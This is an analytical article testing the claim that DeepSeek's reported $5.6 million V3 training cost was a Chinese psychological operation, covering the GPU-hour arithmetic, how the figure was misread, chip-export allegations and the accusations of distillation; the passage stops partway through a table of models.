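# The claim that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost was a Chinese psychological operation

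## What Khosla and Luckey claimed in January 2025

In January 2025 two American technology executives, Neal Khosla and Palmer Luckey, accused the Chinese AI company DeepSeek of publishing a false training cost to damage its American competitors. Both called this a "psyop", or psychological operation, which is a planned effort, usually by a state, to change what a foreign audience believes or does. DeepSeek had reported a cost of about $5.6 million for one AI model, while Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that training his company's GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Khosla made his accusation three days before the American chipmaker Nvidia lost about a sixth of its market value in a single day, and Luckey made his the day after the loss, which is partly why their accusations differ.

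### From R1 to the market fall

Liang Wenfeng, who ran the hedge fund High-Flyer, founded the AI company DeepSeek in 2023, as Fortune (2025) reported, and High-Flyer owned it. The fund trades by algorithm and had about $8 billion, according to Benzinga's *Palmer Luckey Blasts Hysteria Over DeepSeek*. Mok, in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, writes that DeepSeek began as a side project, though Liang had been buying thousands of Nvidia chips since 2021.

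The dispute involves two DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a general language model of the kind behind ChatGPT. DeepSeek-R1, released on 20 January 2025, is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek made it by training V3 further. The company released both models with open weights, meaning that it published their parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run them. The $5.6 million figure is for V3, and DeepSeek published it about a month before releasing R1. The company's engineers calculated it by multiplying the GPU hours used in the official training (a GPU hour is one AI chip working for one hour) by an assumed rental rate. They wrote in the same report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

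DeepSeek charged developers $0.55 per million tokens of new input for R1 (a token is a word or part of one) and $2.21 per million tokens of output (TechNode, 2025). Mok puts R1's price 90% below that of o1, the OpenAI reasoning model it matched on benchmarks. By the afternoon of Sunday 26 January, DeepSeek's assistant had passed ChatGPT to become the top free app in Apple's App Store (Tech Edition, *DeepSeek sparks debate in Silicon Valley*, 2025).

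Investors had bid up Nvidia and a few other companies because they expected that only a handful of firms had the money to compete in AI, as Hetzner (2025) explained in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’* on the morning of Monday 27 January. The week before, the Trump administration had unveiled Stargate, a $500 billion AI programme. If a good model took only a few million dollars and second-rate chips, much of that spending looked doubtful. Nvidia's shares fell 17% that day, wiping nearly $593 billion off the company's value, according to Al Jazeera's *China’s DeepSeek faces questions over claims after shaking up global tech*. They rose nearly 9% on Tuesday, recovering a little under half of the loss.

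### Khosla: a faked cost to support a low price

Khosla posted on X on Friday 24 January, before the stock market had reacted. He wrote that DeepSeek was a "ccp [Chinese Communist Party] state psyop + economic warfare to make american ai unprofitable". He claimed the company was "faking the cost was low to justify setting price low" in the hope that everyone would switch to it and American AI would become less competitive. He ended with "dont take the bait".

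This is an accusation of predatory pricing. A state-backed seller charges less than its costs, and customers leave its competitors, which have to cover their own costs and so lose money. The faked figure supports this by making the low price look like the result of good engineering, so that customers expect the price to last and nobody calls it dumping. Khosla did not spell out that last step, but it is the most natural reading of "justify". He mentioned no share prices, hedge fund or chips, and the harm he had in mind would build up slowly as users switched. Futurism objected to the premise that the industry had profits to lose, writing that "American AI is why American AI is unprofitable."

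Khosla offered no evidence. According to Tech Edition, X users said so in a Community Note (context that users write and rate) attached to his post, and added that his father, Vinod Khosla, is an investor in OpenAI.

Neal Khosla is cofounder and chief executive of Curai Health, which CES's speaker page *Neal Khosla* describes as a chat-based virtual clinic. His father, Vinod Khosla, is a venture capitalist who invested $50 million in OpenAI in 2019, when it was a non-profit, according to The Free Press Journal's *'My Investment In OpenAI Has No Impact On My Opinions'*. Know Your Meme's *Why Is The Tech Industry Freaking Out About 'DeepSeek'?* (2025) describes this investment as a majority stake, but Vinod Khosla never held one.

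Vinod Khosla's son wrote the post, though it could easily be mistaken for the father's because he also has strong views on China. Yann LeCun, as Meta's chief AI scientist, called Vinod Khosla "quite paranoid about China", and Gordon (2026) quoted him as saying "We are in a techno-economic war" in *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla, a vocal Trump critic, agrees with the president*. The father's investment in OpenAI is a fair reason to want evidence before believing the son, but it has no bearing on whether DeepSeek faked its costs.

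The idea had followers by the Monday of the crash, before Luckey posted. Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet culture, divided technology users on X into two camps that day, one expecting the AI bubble to burst and the other "crying 'CCP-funded psyop.'"

### Luckey: a bogus number to move the market

Luckey wrote on Tuesday 28 January, after the market had fallen. He had founded the virtual-reality company Oculus, sold it to Facebook for billions, and then founded Anduril, a defence company. According to the Hoover Institution, he believes the United States has become dangerously dependent on China, and Inquirer described him as a Trump supporter. Because he sells weapons to the United States, he has some interest in how seriously the country takes its rivals, though none of this gives him a stake in OpenAI's prices.

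International Business Times UK's *Palmer Luckey Accuses DeepSeek Of Lying About AI Model Costs* (2025) reproduced Luckey's post. He first conceded that DeepSeek was "legitimately impressive", a point retellings tend to omit, but called the hysteria "an indictment of so many". "The $5M number is bogus," he wrote, claiming that a Chinese hedge fund was pushing it to slow investment in American AI start-ups, to "service their own shorts against American titans like Nvidia", and to hide "sanction evasion". He called America "a fertile bed for psyops like this" because, he said, its media hated its technology companies and wanted President Trump to fail.

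Luckey suspected short selling, in which a trader borrows shares, sells them, and profits by buying them back at a lower price. The suspicion was an obvious one, because High-Flyer was a trading fund and owned DeepSeek, whose release had frightened Nvidia's shareholders. The investor Bill Ackman also wondered whether the fund had profited. Benzinga quotes him as saying, "A fortune could have been made."

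The point about sanctions concerns chips. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on the H800, a chip Nvidia made to comply with earlier US export rules for China. A company with banned chips would have a motive to report a small training run on permitted ones. Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, had told CNBC the week before that his "understanding" was that DeepSeek had 50,000 of the more advanced H100 chips and could not talk about them. Elon Musk replied "Obviously". Al Jazeera noted that Wang gave no evidence.

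Luckey went on television the same day. Fox Business' *Tech mogul doubts DeepSeek claims, says US media fell for 'CCP propaganda'* reports his claims that "they put out that number specifically to harm U.S. companies" and that "useful idiots" in the American media had repeated it. He also complained that DeepSeek had not released the full costs of its two models, and that journalists had ignored how much of its infrastructure spending was unknown.

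That complaint is weaker than "bogus", because a number can be accurate for what it measures and still leave out most of what a reader wants to know. Luckey made both charges without distinguishing between them. A few days later, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, made only the milder one. Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar flags report questioning DeepSeek's cost of developing AI models* quotes a post in which he called the figure "highly misleading" because it excluded research and capital spending (the money spent on buying chips and building data centres).

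His argument for intent was thin. He told Fox Business that DeepSeek had put the news out that way for a reason and that, to judge by share prices, the plan was "accomplishing exactly what they hoped to". This infers a purpose from a result. Investors would have panicked that Monday whether DeepSeek had planned a crash or only published a flattering number. His claim that DeepSeek had no incentive to correct the record was stronger. The company gained from every reader who took $5.6 million for the whole cost, and it did not answer Al Jazeera's request for comment, but many companies would leave a flattering mistake uncorrected without having planned it.

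### Six claims that can be tested separately

Khosla and Luckey described different plots. Khosla accused the Chinese state of using low prices as a weapon. Luckey accused a hedge fund of using the training cost figure itself, and the Communist Party came into his account mainly as the source of the "propaganda" that Americans were falling for. A fund with a short position needs investors to believe the figure for only a day or two, while a state that wants to take over a market by underselling has to bear the losses until its competitors give up. Both plots could be going on at once, but evidence for one would not support the other.

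Between them the two men made six claims:

| Claim | Khosla | Luckey | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The figure is false | Yes | Yes | Whether DeepSeek could have trained V3 in the GPU hours it reported |
| DeepSeek or its owner published it to do harm | Yes | Yes | Internal documents or testimony; failing those, the timing and manner of publication |
| The Chinese state directed it | Yes | Hinted at | Contact between officials and DeepSeek before the release |
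| High-Flyer bet against Nvidia | No | Yes | Trading records |
| The figure hides banned chips | No | Yes | Records of chip purchases and shipments |
| The price was artificially low | Yes | No | What other companies pay to run the same model |

Most of these claims could be true even if the others were false. High-Flyer could have shorted Nvidia even if the figure was honest, because knowing R1's release date in advance would have been enough of an advantage. DeepSeek could own a large stock of smuggled chips and still have trained V3 on H800s for the stated sum. It could also have understated the figure for ordinary reasons, such as impressing engineers it wanted to hire, rather than to move American share prices. The full theory is only as likely as several of these claims all being true.

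The price is probably the easiest to check, because the weights are open. Benzinga reported that Perplexity, an American AI search company, had already launched its own hosted version of R1, and a company that hosts the model has to pay the running costs.

The experts Al Jazeera asked that week were undecided about whether the figure was false, though none called it a fabrication. Pedro Domingos, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Washington, found it plausible that DeepSeek could train a model for $6 million, but thought it also quite possible that the sum covered only the finishing work on models that had cost more. Tim Miller, who works on AI at the University of Queensland, found the breakdown of costs unclear. But he argued against outright fakery because DeepSeek knew that others could reproduce the work fairly easily, and "would have known that they would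 look stupid" if they had lied. Zihan Wang, a doctoral student who had worked on an earlier DeepSeek model, told the critics to try reproducing the work themselves, but did not directly answer whether he believed the figure.

### Better versions of the theory

Other writers soon made a stronger case than Khosla or Luckey had, partly by claiming less. *The DeepSeek Saga Analyzed as a Cognitive Weapon*, an opinion piece in GovCIO Media, draws on Chinese military research to describe what an information campaign built around DeepSeek would look like. The campaigners would take American research and present the result as a Chinese breakthrough, name a cost under $6 million to make American firms look bloated, and give the model away. American journalists and influencers would then connect the story to Nvidia and spread it, many of them without knowing whom they were helping.

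The piece then fits these events to a six-stage model of "algorithmic cognitive warfare" from that research. In this model, operators profile an audience, attract its attention, suggest a conclusion, induce a reaction, intervene to sustain it, and monitor the result.

This version is hard to dismiss because it would work even if the figure were accurate, as long as people misunderstood it. China has also now seen how far one AI story can move American markets, whether or not anyone intended it. But the writer declines to claim that the release was a deliberate attack and concedes that no direct evidence suggests it. The release also fits the six stages only loosely. Most successful product launches attract attention, suggest a conclusion and get a reaction. In a campaign, someone would also have chosen the audience beforehand and steered the discussion afterwards, but the writer names no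 one who did either and cites no document showing it.

In *Is Deepseek more an attack on Wall Street than an AI innovation?*, the venture investor Minevich argues from the market instead. He reports speculation about a "coordinated financial manoeuvre" and repeats social media claims that High-Flyer had put $600–800 million into shorting American shares in the days before the announcement, for a possible profit of $6–8 billion in one day. He adds "if true", and the caution is warranted. A plain short position of that size in Nvidia would have earned about $100–140 million from a 17% fall, and the rumoured profit is nearly sixty times that. Options, which can multiply in value when a share drops sharply, might explain the difference, but Minevich does not mention any.

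The two arguments combined make the strongest version of the theory, which could be true even if the $5.6 million figure is exactly right. In this version, a hedge fund that owns an AI company knows when that company will release something alarming to Nvidia's shareholders. The company states its costs in the narrowest form it can defend, and foreign journalists drop the qualifications. The fund profits, and the Chinese government gets widespread doubt about American spending on AI without spending anything itself. None of these steps is far-fetched, but neither writer documents a trade by the fund or an order from the state.

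## What the DeepSeek-V3 report said, and how it was misread

The figure that Khosla called faked and Luckey called "bogus" comes from the introduction to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The introduction includes a short table with the cost of each training stage, based on an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for each H800.

| Stage | What happens in it | H800 GPU hours | At $2 an hour |
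|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The model learns to predict the next token across 14.8 trillion tokens of text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Context extension | Further training lets it handle inputs of up to 128,000 tokens | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | Example answers and trial and error turn it into a usable assistant | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

Pre-training, which begins with an untrained model, takes up about 96% of the hours in the table. If DeepSeek reported those hours honestly, that rules out Pedro Domingos's suggestion that the $5.6 million might cover only finishing work. The table does have a smaller gap, because it has no line for making the R1-series model whose reasoning DeepSeek used as part of V3's training in the last stage. DeepSeek evidently had that model in some form before it released R1.

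The figures in the DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report are consistent with each other. The report gives 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens, or 3.7 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips. Running that many chips for 3.7 days comes to about 182,000 GPU hours. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 55 days, which fits the statement that pre-training took less than two months. Multiplying 14.8 by 180,000 gives exactly the reported pre-training total of 2,664,000 GPU hours, so the engineers probably multiplied a rounded rate by the number of tokens instead of adding up logged hours. This consistency is not strong evidence that the figures are true, since anyone inventing a training run would also make them agree.

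The $5.576 million figure is an estimate of what training V3 would have cost if DeepSeek had rented the chips at $2 an hour each. DeepSeek actually used its own cluster. heise online's *DeepSeek* called these "hypothetical rental costs", and DatacenterDynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* pointed out that the company did not rent the servers and did more than one training run. The same training would have cost $2.8 million at $1 an hour and $11.2 million at $4. Because the rate is an assumption, the number of hours is the factual claim that someone could have faked.

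American researchers price their training the same way. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), mainly at the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in *Olmo 3* that developers typically convert GPU hours into dollars at market rates, and gave V3's $5.576 million as an example. The institute publishes its models along with the training data and logs. The researchers thought elapsed time was more representative, and reported about 56 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips for their own 32-billion-parameter model. At $2 per GPU hour, this would cost $2.75 million. That figure includes time lost to crashes but, like V3's, leaves out any substantial new research.

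The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report gives the $5.576 million figure and says in the next sentence that the costs "include only the official training of DeepSeek-V3" and exclude "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (In an ablation experiment, researchers change or remove one part of a design to see how much it matters.) A caveat this prominent is hard to reconcile with a plan to pass off the cost of one training run as the total.

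DeepSeek's engineers were certainly advertising, though. The abstract gives 2.788 million GPU hours for the model's "full training" without the caveat, and they put "only" in front of nearly every number. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* warned readers to keep in mind "how important the narrative of compute numbers is to their reporting", but added, "I'd probably do the same in their shoes."

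### Whether the hours are plausible

Outsiders can test the hours, because the arithmetic needed to train a model depends mostly on how many parameters it uses and how much text it processes. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token. Two of these are a multiplication and an addition when the model makes its prediction, and the other four go into working out how to correct the parameter afterwards. V3 uses 37 billion parameters on each token, so pre-training needed about

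6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Spread over 2.664 million hours, this is about 340 trillion operations a second for each chip.

The H800 is rated well above 340 trillion operations a second. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the company's engineers, reports a training speed of 39–44% of the chip's peak for 16-bit arithmetic, depending on the counting method. This implies a 16-bit peak of about 988 trillion operations a second. The peak for 8-bit arithmetic, which V3 also used, is roughly twice as high. The 340 trillion is therefore about 35% of the 16-bit peak and 17% of the 8-bit one, so DeepSeek did not need to run its chips unusually hard to finish in the time it reported.

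The research group Epoch AI did the same calculation and got 23% of the 8-bit peak, because it assumed a slower version of the H800. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* judged it implausible that DeepSeek had underreported the cost, and described the hours as "if anything high" for a model of this design. It said the question was "not why it was so cheap but why it was so expensive," and answered that the chips have to keep exchanging data. Parts of V3 sit on different chips, and nearly every token has to travel between them. If all the traffic had gone over the slower of the cluster's two kinds of connection, a single leg would have taken more than 11 days, and all the legs together could have taken longer than the 55 days of training. DeepSeek's engineers avoided most of the delay by moving data while the chips were calculating and by keeping more of the traffic on the faster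 links.

Measured training speeds also provide a check on DeepSeek's pre-training figure. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek recorded 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 H800s. At that speed, the full 14.8 trillion tokens would take 2.67 million GPU-hours, but this measurement is DeepSeek's own. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper by Nvidia engineers, reports a speed of 1,412 tokens a second per chip for the same model on 1,024 H100s. At that speed, pre-training would take about 2.9 million GPU-hours and cost $5.8 million, compared with DeepSeek's $5.3 million.

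The H800 has the same computing power as the H100 but slower network connections, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates*. Even so, DeepSeek reported about 9% more speed on the H800 than Nvidia later got on the H100. That gap seems unsurprising, because DeepSeek's engineers had tuned their code for one model on one cluster, while Nvidia's were demonstrating a general-purpose library and wrote that their settings might not be the best possible. It is also far too small to justify the word "bogus".

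William Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, used general formulas to estimate V3's training cost at about 2.5 million GPU hours and $2.9 million. His dollar figure is lower than DeepSeek's mainly because he priced a chip at $10,000 a year, or about $1.14 an hour. He called the agreement "remarkably good", but some of it is luck, because two of his choices shift the estimate in opposite directions. He counted a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, where the usual convention counts two, and he assumed that V3 trained mostly on much longer passages than it did.

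These checks show that DeepSeek could have trained V3 in the hours it reported, but not that it did. Anyone can count the parameters because DeepSeek published the weights. It did not publish the training data, so outsiders cannot verify the figure of 14.8 trillion tokens. If the engineers had used 30 trillion, the hours would double and these checks would not reveal it.

A much bigger lie would be harder to sustain. If the true cost had been ten times higher, DeepSeek would have had to train on about 148 trillion tokens or run its chips at about a tenth of the speed Nvidia measured. Meta, by comparison, used about 15 trillion tokens for its largest Llama 3.1 model. A true cost twice as high is more plausible, but $11 million would probably have alarmed Nvidia's shareholders just as much as $5.6 million did, so DeepSeek would have gained little by hiding the difference.

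### Why V3 took so few hours

Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU hours to train, 11 times as many as V3, on about the same amount of text. The programmer Simon Willison made this comparison on his weblog, where he also quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who thought V3 looked like the stronger model. The comparison makes DeepSeek's figure sound suspicious.

Most of the elevenfold gap in hours comes from a difference in design. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so it uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token. V3 is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks (the "experts") plus one that every token passes through, and the model uses eight of the 256 for each token. It therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token. According to Zhao and colleagues, training takes about 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448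 billion for Llama, nearly ten times as many.

DeepSeek's engineers also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. These are faster for the chip to process and take up half the memory, but they are less precise. This and the work on data traffic made less difference to the comparison with Llama than one might expect, because mixture-of-experts models are hard to run efficiently and much of the engineering seems to have gone into making up for that.

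### How readers got the figure wrong

On the evening of the crash, McKenna (2025) reported in Fortune's *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* that DeepSeek said "it made its new R1 model in two months for under $6 million". He put this at 3–5% of what OpenAI had reportedly spent on o1. Both the time and the cost were for V3. The paper DeepSeek published with R1 in January gave no cost, as heise online's *Deepseek-R1* noted.

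DeepSeek disclosed R1's own cost only in September 2025, when *Nature* published Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The updated version of the company's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), breaks the cost down. Turning V3 into R1 took 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 an hour. About two thirds of that went on R1-Zero, a trial version that learned to reason almost entirely by trial and error, and most of the rest went on R1 itself. The total excludes the engineers' earlier experiments with a smaller model on older chips.

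Adding this to V3's $5.576 million gives $5.87 million. So "under $6 million" was right for R1 if one counts both stages of its final training, although McKenna could not have known that. Epoch AI had guessed that the second stage cost about $1 million, more than three times what DeepSeek later reported.

The September figure then led to the opposite mistake. Reuters's *DeepSeek's Hit AI Model Cost Much Less to Train than Reported* (2025) said that R1 "cost only $294,000 to train", but that figure left out the cost of V3, the base model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, reprinted from Nature, explained that the base model had cost about $6 million more, but its subheading still said that DeepSeek made R1 "for $300,000".

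Confusing the two models made little difference to the numbers. Mistaking the cost of one training run for the cost of building DeepSeek's AI mattered more. McKenna's article opened by saying the company's model "was built on a shoestring budget". He later quoted the hedge fund manager Gavin Baker, who had posted the exclusion sentence on X that same day and objected that a $6 million run is possible only for a lab that has already paid for the research behind it. Baker estimated that this research had cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

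PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reported that Bank of America's analysts also called the figure "misleading" because DeepSeek had not included the costs of research, experiments, architectures, algorithms and data. The figure does omit these costs, but DeepSeek had already said so, with a very similar list.

Investors made the most expensive mistake when they compared the cost of this one run with everything American companies were spending on AI. Creative Strategies' *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* called it "an apples-to-oranges comparison". A budget like Stargate's $500 billion pays for data centres that will train many models and run them for customers, while V3's $5.6 million doesn't include building data centres or serving customers. Even Sam Altman's figure of more than $100 million for GPT-4 may not be comparable, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what he included.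 Research staff account for 29–49% of the total in the cost breakdown that Creative Strategies cites, but DeepSeek's table leaves them out. The consultancy also suspected that American executives had reason to quote the largest plausible number because they were raising money. If so, the gap looked wide partly because each side had chosen the definition of cost that suited it.

### Amodei's case that the figure was accurate but misunderstood

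Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the best-known version of this argument, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, on 29 January 2025, the day after Luckey's post. He competes with DeepSeek and was defending American restrictions on selling chips to China, so he had good reason to call the figure false if he thought it was. He took the $6 million "at face value", but added in a footnote that he couldn't be completely sure of it, because outsiders can verify the size of a model but not the number of tokens it was trained on.

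Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed the comparison with American companies. He wrote that DeepSeek did not "do for $6M what cost US AI companies billions". Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, and he thought it was still clearly better than V3 at some important tasks, such as real-world programming. If "a few" means three, V3 cost about a fifth as much to train, which is impressive but a far smaller difference than people were claiming that week. He also thought that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of the American labs.

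He then argued that even this saving was to be expected. By his estimate, the cost of training a model to a given standard was falling about fourfold each year. Anthropic had trained Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier, so an equally good model should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. He also judged V3 to be worse than the leading American models, by enough to halve the expected cost again. It would therefore have been "totally normal" for V3 to cost about an eighth as much as its American rivals. He concluded that it was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve", and that the only new thing was that a Chinese company had got there first. He found the 17% fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling".

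If Amodei was right, investors panicked because they misunderstood an accurate number, and the panic did not require DeepSeek to lie. His acceptance of the figure is more credible because it went against his interests. His claim that V3 was merely on trend is weaker, since it depends on a rate of progress he described as a guess and on his own judgement of a competitor's model. He also gave no GPU hours or token counts for Sonnet, so readers had less information for checking its cost than DeepSeek had provided for V3.

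## What the figure leaves out

Amodei's view that DeepSeek's total spending was close to that of the American labs relied on an unconfirmed report that it had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, published a fuller estimate on 31 January 2025, two days after his essay. It estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion to buy and another $944 million to run. The total is more than 450 times the $5.576 million in the V3 report.

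### The company's chips and the cost of one model

The estimate covers about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and the versions Nvidia made for China. SemiAnalysis believed about 10,000 were H800s and about 10,000 H100s. The rest were presumably H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell to Chinese companies at the time. High-Flyer had also bought 10,000 older A100s in 2021, before the United States restricted them. The fund and DeepSeek shared the Hopper chips, kept them at several sites, and used them for trading and serving customers as well as for research and training.

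The analysts did not show how they had counted the chips. They wrote "we believe", cited no purchase or shipping records, and referred readers who wanted more detail to a model the firm sells. They were more certain of a lower figure, saying they were "confident" that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

According to CyberScoop, the House of Representatives' committee on China reported in April 2025 that High-Flyer had put at least $420 million into DeepSeek. That is 75 times the reported cost of training V3, so the argument that the $5.6 million figure misled people does not depend on the $1.6 billion being accurate.

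On the day the larger estimate came out, David Sacks wrote on X that Dylan Patel, its lead author, "shows that DeepSeek spent over $1 billion on its compute cluster", presenting an estimate as a finding. In the same post, as Fox Business quoted it, he added that the $6 million "at best describes the cost of the final training run only". This was correct, and DeepSeek had said much the same in the V3 report.

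SemiAnalysis compared treating the $5.6 million as the full cost to treating the price of one part as the price of a whole product. A team had spent several months developing one of V3's main techniques, which reduces the memory the model needs while it answers. The firm put DeepSeek's staff at about 150 and reported that some candidates had allegedly received offers above $1.3 million. Even at an average salary of $100,000, a year's pay for 150 people would be $15 million, nearly three times the cost of the training run.

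Sacks was only half right that the figure excludes capital spending. DeepSeek's assumed rental rate of $2 an hour includes some of the chips' purchase price, because anyone who rents out chips has to recover what they cost. SemiAnalysis's $2.5 billion, spread over four years of constant use by 50,000 chips, comes to about $1.45 an hour. On those numbers, the V3 report's figure covers the model's full share of the hardware cost but leaves out the cost of the hours the chips spent on other work or stood idle.

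Gavin Baker objected that only a lab that has already paid for its research can train a model this cheaply. The same applies to hardware. A company starting from nothing would have to buy the chips, and the 2,048 used to train V3 would have cost about $65 million at SemiAnalysis's average price. So investors who wanted to know how cheaply a newcomer could challenge OpenAI needed a much larger number than $5.6 million. But the $1.6 billion is not the cost of V3 either, because the servers also did other work and remained useful afterwards. DeepSeek has never published the total cost of developing V3.

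SemiAnalysis was probably wrong about why DeepSeek left R1's computing needs out of its January paper. The analysts suspected that the number would show DeepSeek had more chips than people supposed. When DeepSeek published the number that September, it was 147,000 GPU hours, which the cluster that trained V3 could have supplied in three days. Unless that number is false too, including it in the January paper would not have revealed any extra chips.

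### Whether restricted chips trained V3

SemiAnalysis wrote that its estimate of 50,000 GPUs was different from Alexandr Wang's earlier claim that DeepSeek owned 50,000 H100s. It put the number of H100s at 10,000. Even that many would be a serious matter, because the United States has restricted H100 sales to China since 2022. Nvidia could sell the H800 there until export controls covered it in 2023, according to The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*. If DeepSeek had 10,000 H800s, it had nearly five times as many as it says it used for V3.

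The House Select Committee on China soon raised the number, announcing in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) that DeepSeek had "reportedly" used more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, which "may" have reached it in breach of export controls. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the lawmakers took their number from SemiAnalysis, so it was not a separate count. It equals SemiAnalysis's figure of 50,000 Hopper chips plus the 10,000 A100s.

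Reuters found better evidence that June. Three people familiar with the matter said DeepSeek had obtained H100s after the ban, but far fewer than 50,000, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. A State Department official spoke of "large volumes" of H100s and said DeepSeek had tried to evade the controls, but would not say whether it had succeeded. Nvidia replied that its review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, "not H100", though it had an interest in giving that answer. Reuters could not verify how many H100s DeepSeek had.

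Only one of the later disclosures concerns the V3 run. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee, wrote to the commerce secretary about documents his committee had obtained from Nvidia. His letter, published by the House Select Committee on China (2026), quotes an internal Nvidia report that V3 "requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". This is probably not independent confirmation from the chipmaker, because the same words appear in the abstract of DeepSeek's own report and an Nvidia employee most likely copied them.

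In the letter, Moolenaar complained that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek train so efficiently on H800s that the export controls had failed to hold the company back. He did not dispute the $5.6 million figure, and his complaint is close to the opposite of Luckey's charge that the figure was a cover for sanctions evasion.

The most specific allegations about banned chips involve a later model. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), an American official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, but would not say how the government knew. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* put the number of chips at several thousand. If true, these allegations make DeepSeek less believable about its hardware in general,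 but they are not evidence about a model it finished in 2024.

Nobody has produced evidence that DeepSeek trained V3 on H100s instead of the H800s it reported. If it did, the company lied about its hardware and perhaps broke American export rules, but the cost would hardly change. The two chips have the same computing power, so the run would have taken about as many GPU hours. The cost would be much higher only if DeepSeek had also hidden most of those hours.

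### Distillation as a hidden cost

DeepSeek's caveat in the V3 report excludes the cost of earlier experiments on data, but it doesn't mention the cost of getting the data. On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made a formal accusation about how DeepSeek got its data. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), also named five other Chinese companies.

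In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model, keeps the answers, and trains another model to imitate them. The second model can gain skills that the first developer spent heavily to develop through failed experiments, hired experts and long training runs. The technique is common and often legitimate, as the agencies acknowledged, but the American companies' terms of use forbid using their models for it.

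The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had carried out distillation in an organised way since at least late 2024, partly to reduce its computing and research costs. They cited the V3 report as the source of the $5.6 million figure and called it "misleading" because it did not include "the true cost of the data acquired through extensive malicious distillation". They did not say that DeepSeek had misreported its GPU hours.

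The NSA, CISA and FBI also gave no sum for the missing cost, which could be tiny or enormous depending on what "true cost" means. OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens of output from GPT-4o, its main model in late 2024. DeepSeek's engineers wrote that they used 1.5 million examples to turn V3 into an assistant. If GPT-4o had written all of them, at a thousand tokens each, they would have cost about $15,000 at list price. To spend another $5.6 million, DeepSeek would have had to buy more than 500 billion tokens. The agencies wrote only of "billions" for all six companies together.

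The "true cost" is large if it includes a share of what OpenAI spent to make GPT-4o capable of those answers, but developers do not normally count costs that way. American labs trained their own models on text scraped from the internet, and nobody adds the expense of writing that text to the cost of GPT-4. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, addresses this scraping as a counterargument.

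Distilled data would not make the reported hours false either. Nearly all of V3's computing went into pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens, and five billion tokens from American models would be about 0.03% of that. A chip takes the same time to process a token regardless of its source. Distillation could still have made V3 a better model for the money and saved DeepSeek some research. Just Security concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much a company gains this way.

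There is reason to think DeepSeek was collecting OpenAI's outputs early enough to affect V3 or R1. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed to be connected with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in 2024. OpenAI later told the House committee that DeepSeek employees had extracted its models' reasoning, CTech reported. SemiAnalysis also said that some of DeepSeek's data seemed to come from OpenAI. *Market Drama Sparked by DeepSeek Rattles Nerves* (Renbarger, 2025) quotes Sacks as saying "they cheated". OpenAI competes with DeepSeek, but Microsoft had less reason to invent an accusation, since it began offering R1 to its own customers in January 2025.

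### Most of the listed models came out too late

The agencies listed twelve American models that they said DeepSeek had distilled to train "their R1 and V3 models". Only those released before the December 2024 version of V3 could have contributed to it, and the $5.576 million covers only that version.

| Released | Models on the agencies' list | DeepSeek models they could have helped train |
|---|---|---|
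| March 2023 to July 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o, and "GPT-4 Mini" if this means GPT-4o mini | The original V3 and R1, and later versions |
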